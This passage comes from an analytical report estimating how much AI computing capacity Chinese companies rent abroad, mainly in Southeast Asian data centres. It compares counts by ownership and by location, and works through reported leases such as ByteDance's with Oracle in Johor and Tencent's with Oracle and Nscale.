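*Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (Stan, 2026) reports a pipeline of 6,000 megawatts, led by Malaysia, and says that the region is planning four times the capacity it runs. That implies about 1,500 megawatts were running across Southeast Asia in August 2026. The true figure may be higher. *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that one Singapore-based developer, DayOne, had passed 1,000 megawatts in billings by October. Some of DayOne's sites may be outside Southeast Asia, however.

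Converting megawatts into chips requires a figure for H100e per megawatt. The Batam estimate implies about 1,170. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that more than 15 million H100e worldwide draw more than 10,000 megawatts, or roughly 1,500 per megawatt. A hall full of original H100s would provide perhaps 700 per megawatt, since each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling.

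If every running megawatt of data-centre capacity in Southeast Asia powered AI chips, the region could hold between 1.8 million and 2.3 million H100e at the first two rates. This ceiling is much lower than King's, but it covers only one region, and it doubles if Stan's figures understate running capacity by half. It casts some doubt on the top of Zakaria's range, because to rent 1.8 million H100e in April 2026, Chinese firms would have needed either nearly all of the region's data-centre power or a large amount in Japan, Europe and the United States.

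Chinese tenants certainly don't have all of this capacity. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* found both Chinese and American companies operating in Johor, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that American hyperscalers are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The worked example below allows for this, starting from Johor's 2,300 contracted megawatts. All its percentages are assumptions.

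| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted power in Johor (megawatts) | 2,300 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| Share already running | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Share of running power that feeds AI chips | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| H100e per megawatt | 700 | 1,170 | 1,500 |
| AI chips running in Johor (H100e) | 258,000 | 807,000 | 2,484,000 |
| Share with Chinese tenants | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Chips with Chinese tenants (H100e) | 103,000 | 484,000 | 1,987,000 |

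In the middle case, Johor alone would supply more than two-thirds of King's minimum, which makes that minimum plausible. But the high case is nineteen times the low case, a wider range than King's own. Several assumptions contribute to this spread. Even an exact list of tenants would remove only the last of the four uncertainties, and the high case would still be almost ten times the low case. The most useful step would be to measure the AI chips running at each site, as Epoch did at Batam.

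If only 1,500 megawatts are running, the high case also exceeds what the whole region can power, so either that regional figure or at least one of the high case's assumptions must be wrong.

Plans and investment totals are even worse guides. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. This money may pay for land and buildings as well as chips, and companies can take years to spend it. *Kapasiti pusat data Malaysia dijangka melonjak* (Zulkifli, 2026) reports that Malaysia's data-centre capacity is expected to rise almost fourfold, but an estimate of today's chips based on planned capacity would include chips that nobody has bought yet.

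### Trade and billing figures

Customs records look like a more direct way to estimate the computing power in Malaysia. Every Nvidia chip there was imported, either loose or inside a server, so an importer should have declared its value. At an assumed price of $50,000 per B200, including its share of the server, $1 billion of imports would be 20,000 chips, or 50,000 H100e. An analyst could add up several years of imports to get an upper limit on the country's Nvidia computing power.

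In practice, adding up imports is an unreliable way to estimate computing capacity in Malaysia. Customs categories tend to mix AI servers with ordinary ones and loose processors with finished machines. Malaysia's large electronics industry also imports processors to build into products for export. Chips smuggled out of the country, as Megaspeed's missing ones may have been, don't appear in export records, so the total would still count them as capacity in Malaysia.

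Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records of chip customers in the country, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). He has asked Washington for the importers' names. The names would identify who brought in the chips, but he would still have to ask each importer who rents them.

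Nvidia's sales to customers billed in Singapore do not measure how many chips are in Southeast Asia or how many are for China. Those customers provided 15% of Nvidia's revenue at the end of 2023, about $2.7 billion, and the share later settled at around 22%, according to Caijing. At $30,000 per chip, $2.7 billion would buy 90,000 H100s.

A billing address shows where the customer receives the invoice, not where the equipment is installed or who uses it. An American cloud company might have its purchasing office in Singapore, buy servers from a factory in Taiwan and install them in Texas. If it installs them in Johor, the user might be in Beijing, Jakarta or London. Caijing reports that more than 99% of the equipment billed to Singapore did not stay there, and that Nvidia denies diverting chips to China through such sales.

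Caijing also writes that large cloud companies sent this equipment on to data centres across Southeast Asia. That is hard to believe for most of the equipment, because it would need too much electricity. If Nvidia made 12 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, and 22% of Nvidia's went to the region, that would be 2.6 million H100e. At the Batam rate, they would need about 2,300 megawatts, 50% more than all the data centres that were operating in Southeast Asia. Many of the chips billed in Singapore must therefore be outside the region.

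Even a complete map of where the chips are would not show who uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large clusters around the world, warns that many of the systems in its data are available remotely, so a system's location does not necessarily determine its users.

### How much renting adds to China's own chips

King's article gives two figures for how much rented chips increase China's computing power. A "modest share" of US cloud capacity could already add over 60%, and ChinaTalk's million would add at least 80%. The figures differ mainly because the first apparently uses King's floor of 670,000, while the second uses the larger ChinaTalk estimate, which is Zakaria's. But both also depend on the size of China's own stock, and the two percentages don't fit a single stock size very well. For 670,000 to add more than 60%, China must have less than 1.12 million H100e of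 its own, in which case a million rented chips would add about 90% or more. "At least 80%" would still be true, but oddly low. King may have used a larger stock for the second figure or left a margin for error.

The table recomputes both.

| China's own stock | Size, H100e | Increase from 670,000 rented | Increase from 1,026,000 rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate of chips that China owns | 1,050,000 | 64% | 98% |
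| ChinaTalk: legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1,364,000 | 49% | 75% |
| ChinaTalk: the same, plus its estimate of smuggled chips | 1,816,000 | 37% | 56% |
| ChinaTalk: the same, with Epoch's estimate of smuggled chips | 2,024,000 | 33% | 51% |

The same number of rented chips can therefore have half the effect, depending on which estimate of China's stock is used. Leaving out smuggled chips is hard to defend when the question is how much computing power Chinese firms have, because those chips provide computing power too. Epoch AI estimates that they make up about a third of China's total, which implies a stock of around 2 million chips and supports the last row. With that stock, King's minimum estimate of rented chips adds a third to China's computing power, about half the increase her article suggests.

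The stock is also growing. Caijing reports that China's industry ministry put the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026 (one EFLOPS is a thousand PFLOPS). This is 37% more than the National Data Administration's figure for six months earlier, though the two agencies may count differently. The capacity equals about 2.2 million H100e if the operations are 16-bit, or 1.1 million if they are 8-bit. Adding 670,000 rented chips would increase it by 30% in the first case and 61% in the second, which is almost exactly King's published figure.

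## The view that rented chips are not part of China's stock

King and ChinaTalk treat rented chips as an addition to China's computing power. Epoch AI and Erich Grunewald, who wrote the CNAS smuggling study with Tim Fist, accept that Chinese companies rent chips abroad but leave them out of the Chinese total. Epoch AI counts the chips that Chinese companies own, and Grunewald forecast how many chips China would acquire in 2026.

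### How Epoch assigns a chip to an owner

Epoch AI publishes its count in an online database, *AI Chip Owners*, which it says tracks "ownership, not usage". The database divides the chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei have delivered among their buyers. If a company gets its computing power from a cloud provider, Epoch AI assigns the chips to the provider.

ByteDance is one of Oracle's customers. Oracle's capital spending was about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, roughly half of Meta's for that year. Oracle leases its data centres, so most of the money bought computing equipment. From this and Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought 7–8% of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025, or just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters. About half went to a campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, which left around 250,000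 H100e for other customers. If ByteDance leased 10,000 of those, Epoch's figures for Oracle and China would not change, because the calculation doesn't consider who leases the chips.

These figures also limit how much ByteDance could have rented from Oracle at the time. The research firm Omdia estimates that Oracle bought another 125,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. Excluding smaller earlier purchases, Oracle had about 375,000 H100e for customers outside Abilene by September 2025. That is just over a third of Zakaria's median for all Chinese renting in April 2026.

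Epoch AI estimates China's stock as a whole, not company by company. It adds up the Nvidia and AMD chips designed for the Chinese market, the Nvidia A100s that Chinese customers bought before the 2022 controls, and all of Huawei's AI chips. It estimates that these came to about 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, just over 5% of the world's total, while Google alone owned about 5 million. Epoch AI found that China's share had fallen over time.

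Besides rented chips, the 5% excludes smuggled chips and those made by Chinese companies other than Huawei. Epoch's database launched without smuggled chips, and Epoch AI (2026) added them on 30 April as a separate category that users have to switch on. Including Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips raises the Chinese share to between 8% and 9%. Huawei is the only Chinese chipmaker Epoch tracks. Zakaria counts about 200,000 H100e made by the others, which would add another percentage point.

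Some chips that Chinese companies own outside China are probably missing too. Epoch identifies Chinese purchases mainly by chip model, so if a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm bought ordinary B200s, Epoch would most likely have put them under "Other".

### The newer figure of 10%

Epoch AI released a newer estimate, *Geopolitics of AI*, in October 2026, but it counts chips by location. By that count, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78%. The estimate relies on customs records, which are useful because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

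The 5% and 10% figures don't show that Chinese ownership has doubled, because they come from different data and periods, and a count by location can include smuggled chips and chips that foreign companies own in China. Epoch's ownership data still end in December 2025, so just over 5% remains its latest count by owner. Neither figure for China includes a rented server in Johor, because it counts toward Malaysia by location and toward the cloud company's home country by owner.

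In the October data, China also has 18% of the world's AI chips by number. If those chips provide only 10% of the computing power, the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. A Chinese company that rents B200s abroad therefore gets much better hardware than it could typically get at home.

### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

Grunewald expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. The B300 is a newer Nvidia chip with about the same peak 8-bit speed as the B200. At 2.5 H100e per chip, his forecast is 800,000 H100e, with a range of 375,000 to 1.5 million. (At 2.3, the central figure would be about 740,000.)

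| Source | Share of forecast | B300-equivalents | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports of Nvidia's H200 | about 60% | 192,000 | 480,000 |
| Huawei chips made in China | about 25% | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Huawei chips made abroad through intermediaries | about 15% | 48,000 | 120,000 |
| Total | 100% | 320,000 | 800,000 |

Grunewald estimated that this would be enough to train about six models the size of xAI's Grok 4 at the same time. He expected the Abilene campus alone to hold roughly the same amount.

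The largest part of the forecast was H200 imports, which depended on decisions in Washington and Beijing. To meet the forecast, China would have had to import about 480,000 H200s, equal to the full reported allowance of 75,000 per customer for more than six customers. Nvidia had shipped none by the end of January 2026, and in April Epoch AI still described it as preparing to export them. If no H200s arrived and nothing replaced them, the forecast would fall to 320,000 H100e.

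Grunewald expected less growth from Huawei because China is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Chinese factories can probably make more processors than they have memory for. He expected production to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028, as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands. Epoch AI is less optimistic. It expects Huawei to produce under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and says this could drop to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory.

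The figure of 120,000 H100e for smuggling and foreign manufacture looks low, because Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 480,000 H100e in 2025 alone. Smuggling might have fallen if legal H200s had become easy to buy, but SemiAnalysis reports more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips in China, which suggests that smuggling did not fall.

Even the full 800,000 H100e would probably not have stopped China's share from falling. To keep 5% of the world's stock, Chinese companies need 5% of all new computing power, so 800,000 H100e would be enough only if the world added at most 16 million. The world probably added more than that in 2026, since Nvidia had almost tripled its yearly shipments in 2025.

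Grunewald discusses rented chips but leaves them out of China's stock, because renting a chip doesn't change who owns it. He thought one of the omitted clusters, which ByteDance uses through Oracle, might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer, more than three-quarters of everything he expected China to acquire that year.

### Why these analysts keep rentals separate

Purchases are easier to trace than rentals. Nvidia reports its revenue, the large cloud companies report their spending, and some neoclouds publish even more. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, discloses its number of chips and its electrical capacity, so Epoch AI can estimate that it had between 811,000 and 866,000 H100e at the end of 2025. The top of that range is 7% above the bottom, while the top of Zakaria's range for Chinese rentals is three times the bottom. Adding rentals to purchases therefore gives a total that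 is less certain than the figure for purchases alone.

This argument is weaker for smuggled chips, which Chinese companies own but outsiders can hardly trace. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips has a proportionally wider range than Zakaria's estimate of rented ones. Counts based on ownership can also contain errors. In April 2026 Epoch found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e. That is nearly as many as Zakaria estimates all Chinese companies rent, though correcting the error changes China's share by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

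Counting by owner also ensures that each chip is counted only once. This is harder when counting by tenant, because some chips have several tenants. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers. If analysts added Chinese rentals to the Chinese total without removing them from the American total, the national shares would add up to more than 100%.

A company that buys a chip can use it for as long as it works, or sell it, while a company that rents one has to negotiate again when the lease runs out, perhaps at a higher price or against other customers. Renting can also give a developer less control over how the cluster is set up. Chinese privacy law makes it harder to send some kinds of data abroad, and responses from a distant data centre take longer to reach users. An H100e in Johor may therefore be worth less to a Chinese company than one in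 Shanghai, even if the chips are identical.

But renting almost all its chips hasn't held OpenAI back. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 it was using more computing power than all Chinese companies together owned, not counting smuggled chips. OpenAI would look like a minor company if chips were counted by owner. Its position differs from ByteDance's mainly because OpenAI and the companies it rents from have the same government, which has no export controls against it.

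### The leverage argument

The most political reason for leaving out rented chips is that the United States has ways to cut off access to them. Once a chip is in China, the US government has no practical way to get it back. A rented chip is usable only while its owner outside China keeps supplying power, repairs and network access. If that owner is American, the US government can order it to stop. If the owner is Malaysian or Japanese, the US government can threaten to withhold the licences or new Nvidia chips that its business needs. In a conflict, the host country's government could also seize the chips.

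On this view, heavy renting makes Chinese companies more dependent on the United States, and counting rented chips in China's stock would hide this. Suppose a Chinese company needs 20,000 H100e to serve its users. If it owns them in China, new American rules affect only its next purchase, but if it rents them from an American cloud company, the rules could stop its service within days. It would then have to find replacements in a market where it cannot get many of the best chips.

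The leverage is weaker over training than over serving users, because a finished model is a set of files that the company can copy home. A company renting 10,000 H100e could complete the 2.8 million chip-hours of training behind DeepSeek's V3 in 12 days, if it used the chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did. Ending its access in the third week would hold back its next model, but it would still have the one it had just trained.

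The US government would also need to know which customers to cut off. A Chinese company could rent through a shell company or a reseller, and a provider in a third country may not check its customers carefully. The United States could probably still deny Chinese companies most of the world's rentable computing power, because American companies own so much of it. But small rentals would be harder to stop than the rental of a dedicated cluster.

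Using the leverage would also reduce the cloud companies' revenue, and might leave the countries that host the data centres with empty buildings. Chinese companies that expect to be cut off have more reason to buy from Huawei, even if its chips are worse. The leverage is therefore probably greatest while Washington does not use it. The licence rule of November 2026 is its first large-scale test.

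### A falling share and the newest chips

The main objection to these counts is that they can make China appear to fall behind while its companies use the newest American chips. King writes that export controls "appear to be working" when judged by what China owns, but she also puts the possible gain from rentals at over 60%.

Export controls can themselves create a gap between American and Chinese chip ownership. If a Chinese company wants 10,000 B200s but can't buy them, it may lease them from an American cloud company that buys them instead. Epoch's data would then show American ownership rising by the equivalent of 25,000 H100s and Chinese ownership staying the same. The controls would appear to have worked, even though the Chinese company has the computing power it wanted.

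Counting Zakaria's median estimate for rentals, Chinese companies could have used about 10% of the world's AI computing power, rather than 5%. Adding Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips raises this to about 14%. Counting rentals can also change the trend. Suppose the world's stock doubles from 20 million to 40 million H100e, while Chinese companies go from owning 1 million to 1.5 million and from renting 1 million to 2.5 million. The share they own falls from 5% to less than 4%, but the share they can use stays at 10%.

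Epoch and Grunewald can answer that they never claimed their figures measure what Chinese companies can use. Epoch says in several places that its Chinese totals exclude offshore cloud computing, and Grunewald mentions the rentals next to his forecast. They list rentals separately so that readers can include them when estimating what Chinese companies can run and exclude them when estimating what China would keep if foreign providers cut it off.

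This is a good answer as long as there is a second line for Chinese rentals and people read it. 何's report on the October figures attributes China's low share to weaker chips and export controls and doesn't mention rentals. Epoch has no figure for Chinese rentals, so anyone who wants to add them to its 5% has to take one from ChinaTalk or King.

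## Reported clusters in Southeast Asia

Another way to estimate the total is to add up the deals that journalists and officials have described. Most of these deals are in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore, the four countries that face tighter US limits on AI chips because Chinese firms rent computing power there, according to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026). Several reports give no chip count, and the largest counts are for chips the owners may not have installed yet.

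Nearly all the facts about these deals come from three newspapers. The Wall Street Journal reported on Aolani Cloud, INF Tech and the engineers with hard drives, the Financial Times on Nscale and Tencent, and the New York Times on the region's data centres as a group. Most of their sources are unnamed people who know about the deals. Dozens of websites have covered the deals, mostly using these reports, so articles that give the same number are usually not independent evidence for it.

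### ByteDance and Oracle in Malaysia

ByteDance's capacity with Oracle in Johor is the largest reported cluster in the region, but its chip count is among the least certain. Grunewald, an analyst, forecast that it might reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. That is 625,000 H100e, or 61% of Zakaria's median for all the computing power that Chinese companies rent. The forecast does not show how many chips were running when he made it.

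The cluster almost certainly exists and is very large. SemiAnalysis credits Oracle's relationship with ByteDance for turning Johor into the world's second-largest AI hub, and expects the two companies to expand together into many other countries. The firm tracks monthly orders and shipments of Nvidia's newest racks, so its paying clients may have a better estimate of the cluster's size than the public does.

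Grunewald's figure of 625,000 H100e for ByteDance looks more like the size of the whole arrangement than a count of chips running in mid-2026. By Epoch's figures, Oracle had about 375,000 H100e for all its customers outside the Abilene campus by September 2025. If it kept buying at the same pace, about 170,000 H100e a quarter, and kept sending half to Abilene, it would have had about 625,000 outside Abilene by the end of June 2026. For ByteDance alone to have that many, Oracle must have bought faster or left almost nothing for its other customers. It probably did buy faster, since Nvidia's shipments were growing quickly, but it also had to fill its site at Batam and its other data centres around the world.

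Electricity was less of a constraint. At the power per H100e that Epoch found at Batam, 625,000 H100e would need about 530 megawatts, less than a quarter of the power that customers have contracted for in Johor.

King's minimum for all Chinese renting may also depend on Grunewald's forecast for Johor. His figure, Tencent's cluster in Japan and INF Tech's in Indonesia add up to 668,000 H100e, close to her minimum of 670,000. The match could be a coincidence, and adding only these three would mean she left out Aolani, which was in the news two months before she wrote. But if she did use his figure, more than 90% of what she describes as known rentals comes from one forecast.

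ByteDance also deals with data centre landlords in Malaysia. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that covers Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital helped to establish in 2017. Bridge opened a Malaysian facility for ByteDance in 2022 and raised about $2.8 billion from international banks in 2025. A landlord like Bridge usually doesn't own the servers in its buildings. If Oracle owns the servers in this facility, the Johor figure already includes them, and if ByteDance owns them, they aren't rented. The facility therefore can't be added to the total until the servers' owner is known.

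### Aolani's 36,000 chips

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported plans for another ByteDance cluster in Malaysia, which a little-known company, Aolani Cloud, would own and operate. It would have 500 of Nvidia's NVL72 racks, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Each rack holds 72 B200 chips, for a total of 36,000, or 90,000 H100e. Aolani would get the racks from Aivres, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, for about $2.5 billion. ByteDance wants the cluster for research and development.

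Aolani dates from late 2023, has a holding company in the Cayman Islands, and has leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. A spokesperson told the Journal that the company was running about $100 million worth of hardware, 4% of the value of the planned cluster. At $30,000 to $40,000 per H100, including its share of the server, $100 million buys 2,500 to 3,300 chips, so Aolani probably had about 3,000 H100e running. Counting the whole plan as installed capacity would overstate Aolani's fleet thirtyfold.

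w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) describes a planned deployment, although its headline presents the chips as already in place. The article also gives 500 as the number of GPUs, but that is the number of racks.

It is unclear who is funding the expansion, though someone has reportedly made the first payments. A small cloud company can raise this kind of money if its lenders trust the tenant. Nscale, a British neocloud, borrowed $105 million, or about $46,000 per chip, to finance 2,304 B200s in Norway, and the loan agreement names Nscale's contract with a ByteDance subsidiary. On the same terms Aolani could borrow about $1.6 billion, and prepayments from ByteDance might cover some of the rest. The plan is not absurd for a company of Aolani's size, but it depends heavily on ByteDance.

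None of the companies seems to have denied the plan. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that several of its teams vet every cloud partner before supplying it, and that the export rules are designed to allow clouds outside the controlled countries. The Decoder contrasts the plan, under which Aolani's chips would stay and run in Malaysia, with earlier reports of chips leaving Southeast Asian data centres for China.

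It is unclear how many of the 500 racks have arrived. Faisal reports that Nvidia halted some sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the US announced its new licence rule in November. Any racks that Aolani had not received by then may never arrive.

### Hard drives and 300 servers

In the smallest and best-known Malaysian case, engineers from a Chinese company flew to the country in 2025 with training data on hard drives and used it on about 300 rented servers. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so 300 would hold about 2,400 chips, equal to 2,400 H100e if they were H100s.

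Carrying data by hand can be faster than sending it over the internet. Over a steady connection of one gigabit per second, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes about three months to send, while a flight from Beijing takes hours. According to a brief by OODAloop, people in the industry said that smuggling chips into China had become harder, partly because of American pressure, and that this pushed companies to take their data to chips abroad. If they are right, some of the growth in rented capacity has replaced smuggling, and adding old smuggling rates to new rental figures would overstate Chinese companies' total computing power.

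This is stronger evidence than a contract because the engineers used the servers. But they went there to train a model, and the company may have returned the servers afterward. The 2,400 H100e therefore belong in a count for early 2025, but perhaps not in one for December 2026.

The Malaysian government looked into the reports that followed. In June 2025 its trade ministry said that servers with AI chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions (Fortune, 2025). The ministry also promised to help other governments monitor trade covered by their own export controls. The Chinese government replied that it required Chinese firms to obey local laws. If the servers were not controlled goods, Malaysian officials had little reason to record who used them, which may be why the trade minister later had to ask the US government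 for the names of importers.

### Moonshot in Thailand

In July 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot AI had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). He said Moonshot had trained on the chips, which were reportedly GB300s. It is unclear whether Moonshot has responded.

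Kratsios's claim is about chips that Moonshot had already used, and the US government may have intelligence that journalists lack. But the claim has no public chip count and no named owner or data centre. The government's knowledge also seems to have been incomplete. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August a US agency was still mapping how Chinese AI firms legally rent Nvidia chips abroad, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to the practice.

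Thailand therefore has to be counted as an unknown in the total. The resulting error is probably small unless the cluster was enormous. For example, 10,000 GB300s would be 25,000 H100e, about 2% of Zakaria's median. The claim could still matter a great deal when assessing Moonshot, which is much smaller than ByteDance or Tencent.

### Indonesia

INF Tech's cluster of about 2,300 Blackwell chips (5,750 H100e) is one of the better-documented cases in the region. The evidence identifies the tenant, country and number of chips, and indicates that the chips are in use. The cluster is easy to confuse with Nscale's cluster in Norway, which has 2,304 B200s but a different tenant.

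ByteDance was considering a larger cluster in Indonesia in March 2026, with more than 7,000 B200s, according to Tom's Hardware. That would be at least 17,500 H100e, three times INF Tech's cluster. Because it was only under consideration, it should be treated as the least certain kind of planned capacity, much less certain than deals for which someone has paid.

The newest Indonesian deal is between Tencent and Nscale. On 1 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that it would give Tencent access to 6,000 GB300 chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) labels the story "Rumor" because the newspaper's sources are unnamed. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) says Tencent plans to lease the capacity, which suggests that Tencent was not yet using the chips.

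The count of 6,000 is ambiguous because a GB300 is strictly a module with two B300 chips and one ordinary processor, but journalists often use the name for a single chip. The deal provides 15,000 H100e if Tencent is getting 6,000 single chips, and 30,000 if it is getting 6,000 modules. Reports on Aolani don't have this ambiguity because they also give the number of racks.

Oracle's site at Batam, with 84,000 H100e running, is much larger than any of these clusters, but it could serve ByteDance, Tencent, both or neither.

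### Nscale's Chinese contracts as a whole

The Indonesian lease is part of about $3 billion in agreements between Nscale and Chinese companies. ByteDance's leases are for capacity in Norway and Iceland. Nscale also discussed a deal with Alibaba, but EconoTimes does not describe it as final. The other Chinese customers are unnamed.

Nscale can have delivered very little of the $3 billion in computing so far. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nscale's revenue was $33.0 million in 2025 and $140.6 million in the first half of 2026. Even if all of it came from Chinese customers, it would be less than 6% of the value of the agreements. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that ByteDance's subsidiary provided 73% of the 2025 revenue, or about $24 million.

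Tencent's other overseas leases cost $70,000 to $80,000 per chip. At those prices, the $3 billion total would pay for roughly 37,500 to 43,000 chips, or 94,000 to 107,000 H100e. Tencent's 6,000 chips in Indonesia would account for only about $450 million of that. Most of Nscale's business with Chinese companies is therefore probably in Europe, even if the 6,000 are modules with two chips each.

Nscale may not be allowed to deliver all of this computing power. *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company now has to apply for a US licence to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland.

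### Singapore's operators and contracts

Singapore matters more as a place for companies to sign contracts than to keep chips. For example, ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., signed a contract with the British company Nscale for 2,304 chips in Norway. A count by the customer's address would wrongly place those chips in Singapore.

Contracts like this are also hard to find. Nscale filed its prospectus for a New York listing in September 2026 without naming its biggest customer. Spring's name appears in a supporting loan agreement, and the Financial Times connected it to ByteDance, as Dina explains. Neither document mentions ByteDance. Other Chinese tenants may rent through subsidiaries that journalists have not traced.

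Chinese companies probably rent some chips in Singapore itself. Alibaba and ByteDance have sent training jobs to data centres in Singapore and Malaysia, according to TechSpot's summary of a Financial Times report, but the summary gives no chip count. Carnegie Endowment researchers believe the two companies have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

Megaspeed is the most important operator based in Singapore. It has spent over $4 billion on Nvidia's chips, and its biggest customer, Alibaba, helped finance it, according to the New York Times investigation that Faisal summarises. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips, and Nvidia counted about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites.

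The computing power of those 86,000 chips in H100e depends on their age. Epoch counts each of the 50,000 missing chips as about 2.2 H100e, which would put the chips on site at about 190,000 H100e. But $4 billion for 136,000 chips is about $29,000 each, a low price for Blackwells, so many of Megaspeed's chips may be H100s or H200s. If all those on site were, they would total 86,000 H100e. Alibaba is the main customer but not the only one, so its share is smaller than these totals by an unknown amount.

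Alibaba's role as a backer also makes it less clear that it rents these chips in the usual sense. If Alibaba only lent the provider money to buy the chips, it is still a renter, but if it controls the provider, it is closer to an owner.

Megaspeed's chips may no longer be serving Alibaba. Nvidia has removed Megaspeed from its partner network. In November 2026 the Malaysian authorities advised data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). If the operators follow the advice, the chips will stay in Malaysia without power until someone else takes them over. Nvidia's count is therefore evidence of how many chips Megaspeed had installed at the time of the count, but a poor guide to how many were running in December.

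### Tencent's 100,000 chips from Oracle

Tencent's largest known lease covers more than one country. It has signed a five-year deal for about 100,000 advanced chips in several Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Dina (2026) summarises in *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*. Tencent is paying about 30% of the roughly $7 billion price upfront. People familiar with the matter called it Tencent's biggest overseas lease with an American cloud provider.

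The chip model is not public. The lease would be equal to 100,000 H100e if the chips are H100s or H200s, and 250,000 if they are B200s or B300s. B200s or B300s seem more likely, because the price of $70,000 per chip is close to the $80,000 per B200 that Tencent's deal in Japan works out to. This isn't conclusive, since the two contracts may run for different lengths of time. Over five years, $70,000 per chip is about $1.60 an hour.

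Some of the chips may already be working. Tencent's cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, which its chief financial officer blamed on heavy spending on AI infrastructure and prepayments for computing. But Tencent could have prepaid before the chips arrived, so its accounts don't show whether Oracle had installed them.

Dina also reports that Tencent plans to use its computing power for its own models first, and that Tencent Cloud could later rent it out. Adding Tencent's lease to the capacity that other Chinese companies rent from Tencent Cloud would then count the same chips twice.

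Together with Grunewald's forecast for ByteDance, this lease would bring the capacity Oracle rents to Chinese companies in the region to 875,000 H100e. That is more than double the total capacity Epoch thinks Oracle had outside Abilene in September 2025. Oracle was spending fast enough to make such growth possible by late 2026, but the size of the increase is a reason to doubt that both arrangements were running at full size.

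### The New York Times count of data centres

The New York Times estimated Chinese involvement across the region from investment filings, trade records and industry data rather than by adding up deals. It found 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them (34%), as Faisal reports.

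Taking 34% of the region's computing power does not give a reliable estimate of how much Chinese companies rent there. Southeast Asia's running data centres could power roughly 1.8 million H100e if they held only AI chips, and 34% of that is about 614,000, close to King's 670,000. The calculation assumes three things, none of which is likely to be true: that the 29 data centres are of average size, that they contain only AI chips, and that Chinese companies rent all of those chips.

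The size of the sites alone could change the estimate several-fold. If the 29 sites average 10 megawatts and a fifth of their power goes to chips rented by Chinese tenants, they hold about 68,000 H100e for those tenants at the Batam rate. If they average 50 megawatts and the share is four-fifths, they hold almost 1.4 million.

The category also mixes ownership with use. A data centre with a Chinese shareholder might serve only American companies, in which case Chinese companies would not be renting its chips. Faisal describes the test as applying to the company that built the site, so a developer with one Chinese customer in Johor might bring its other buildings into the count. The count could also be too low, because the newspaper found "at least" 29 and could easily have missed a tenant like Spring in the other 56.

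The investment figure in the same article has similar problems. By the end of September, American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with Chinese relationships that build, supply or operate data centres in the region. At Aolani's price of about $69,000 per chip, that would buy 108,000 B200s, or 270,000 H100e. But much of the money probably went into land, buildings and power, and companies can borrow far more than their investors put in.

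If about a third of the region's large data centres have some Chinese connection, Chinese demand is a normal part of the market there, and the named deals are unlikely to be the only ones.

### Adding up the named deals

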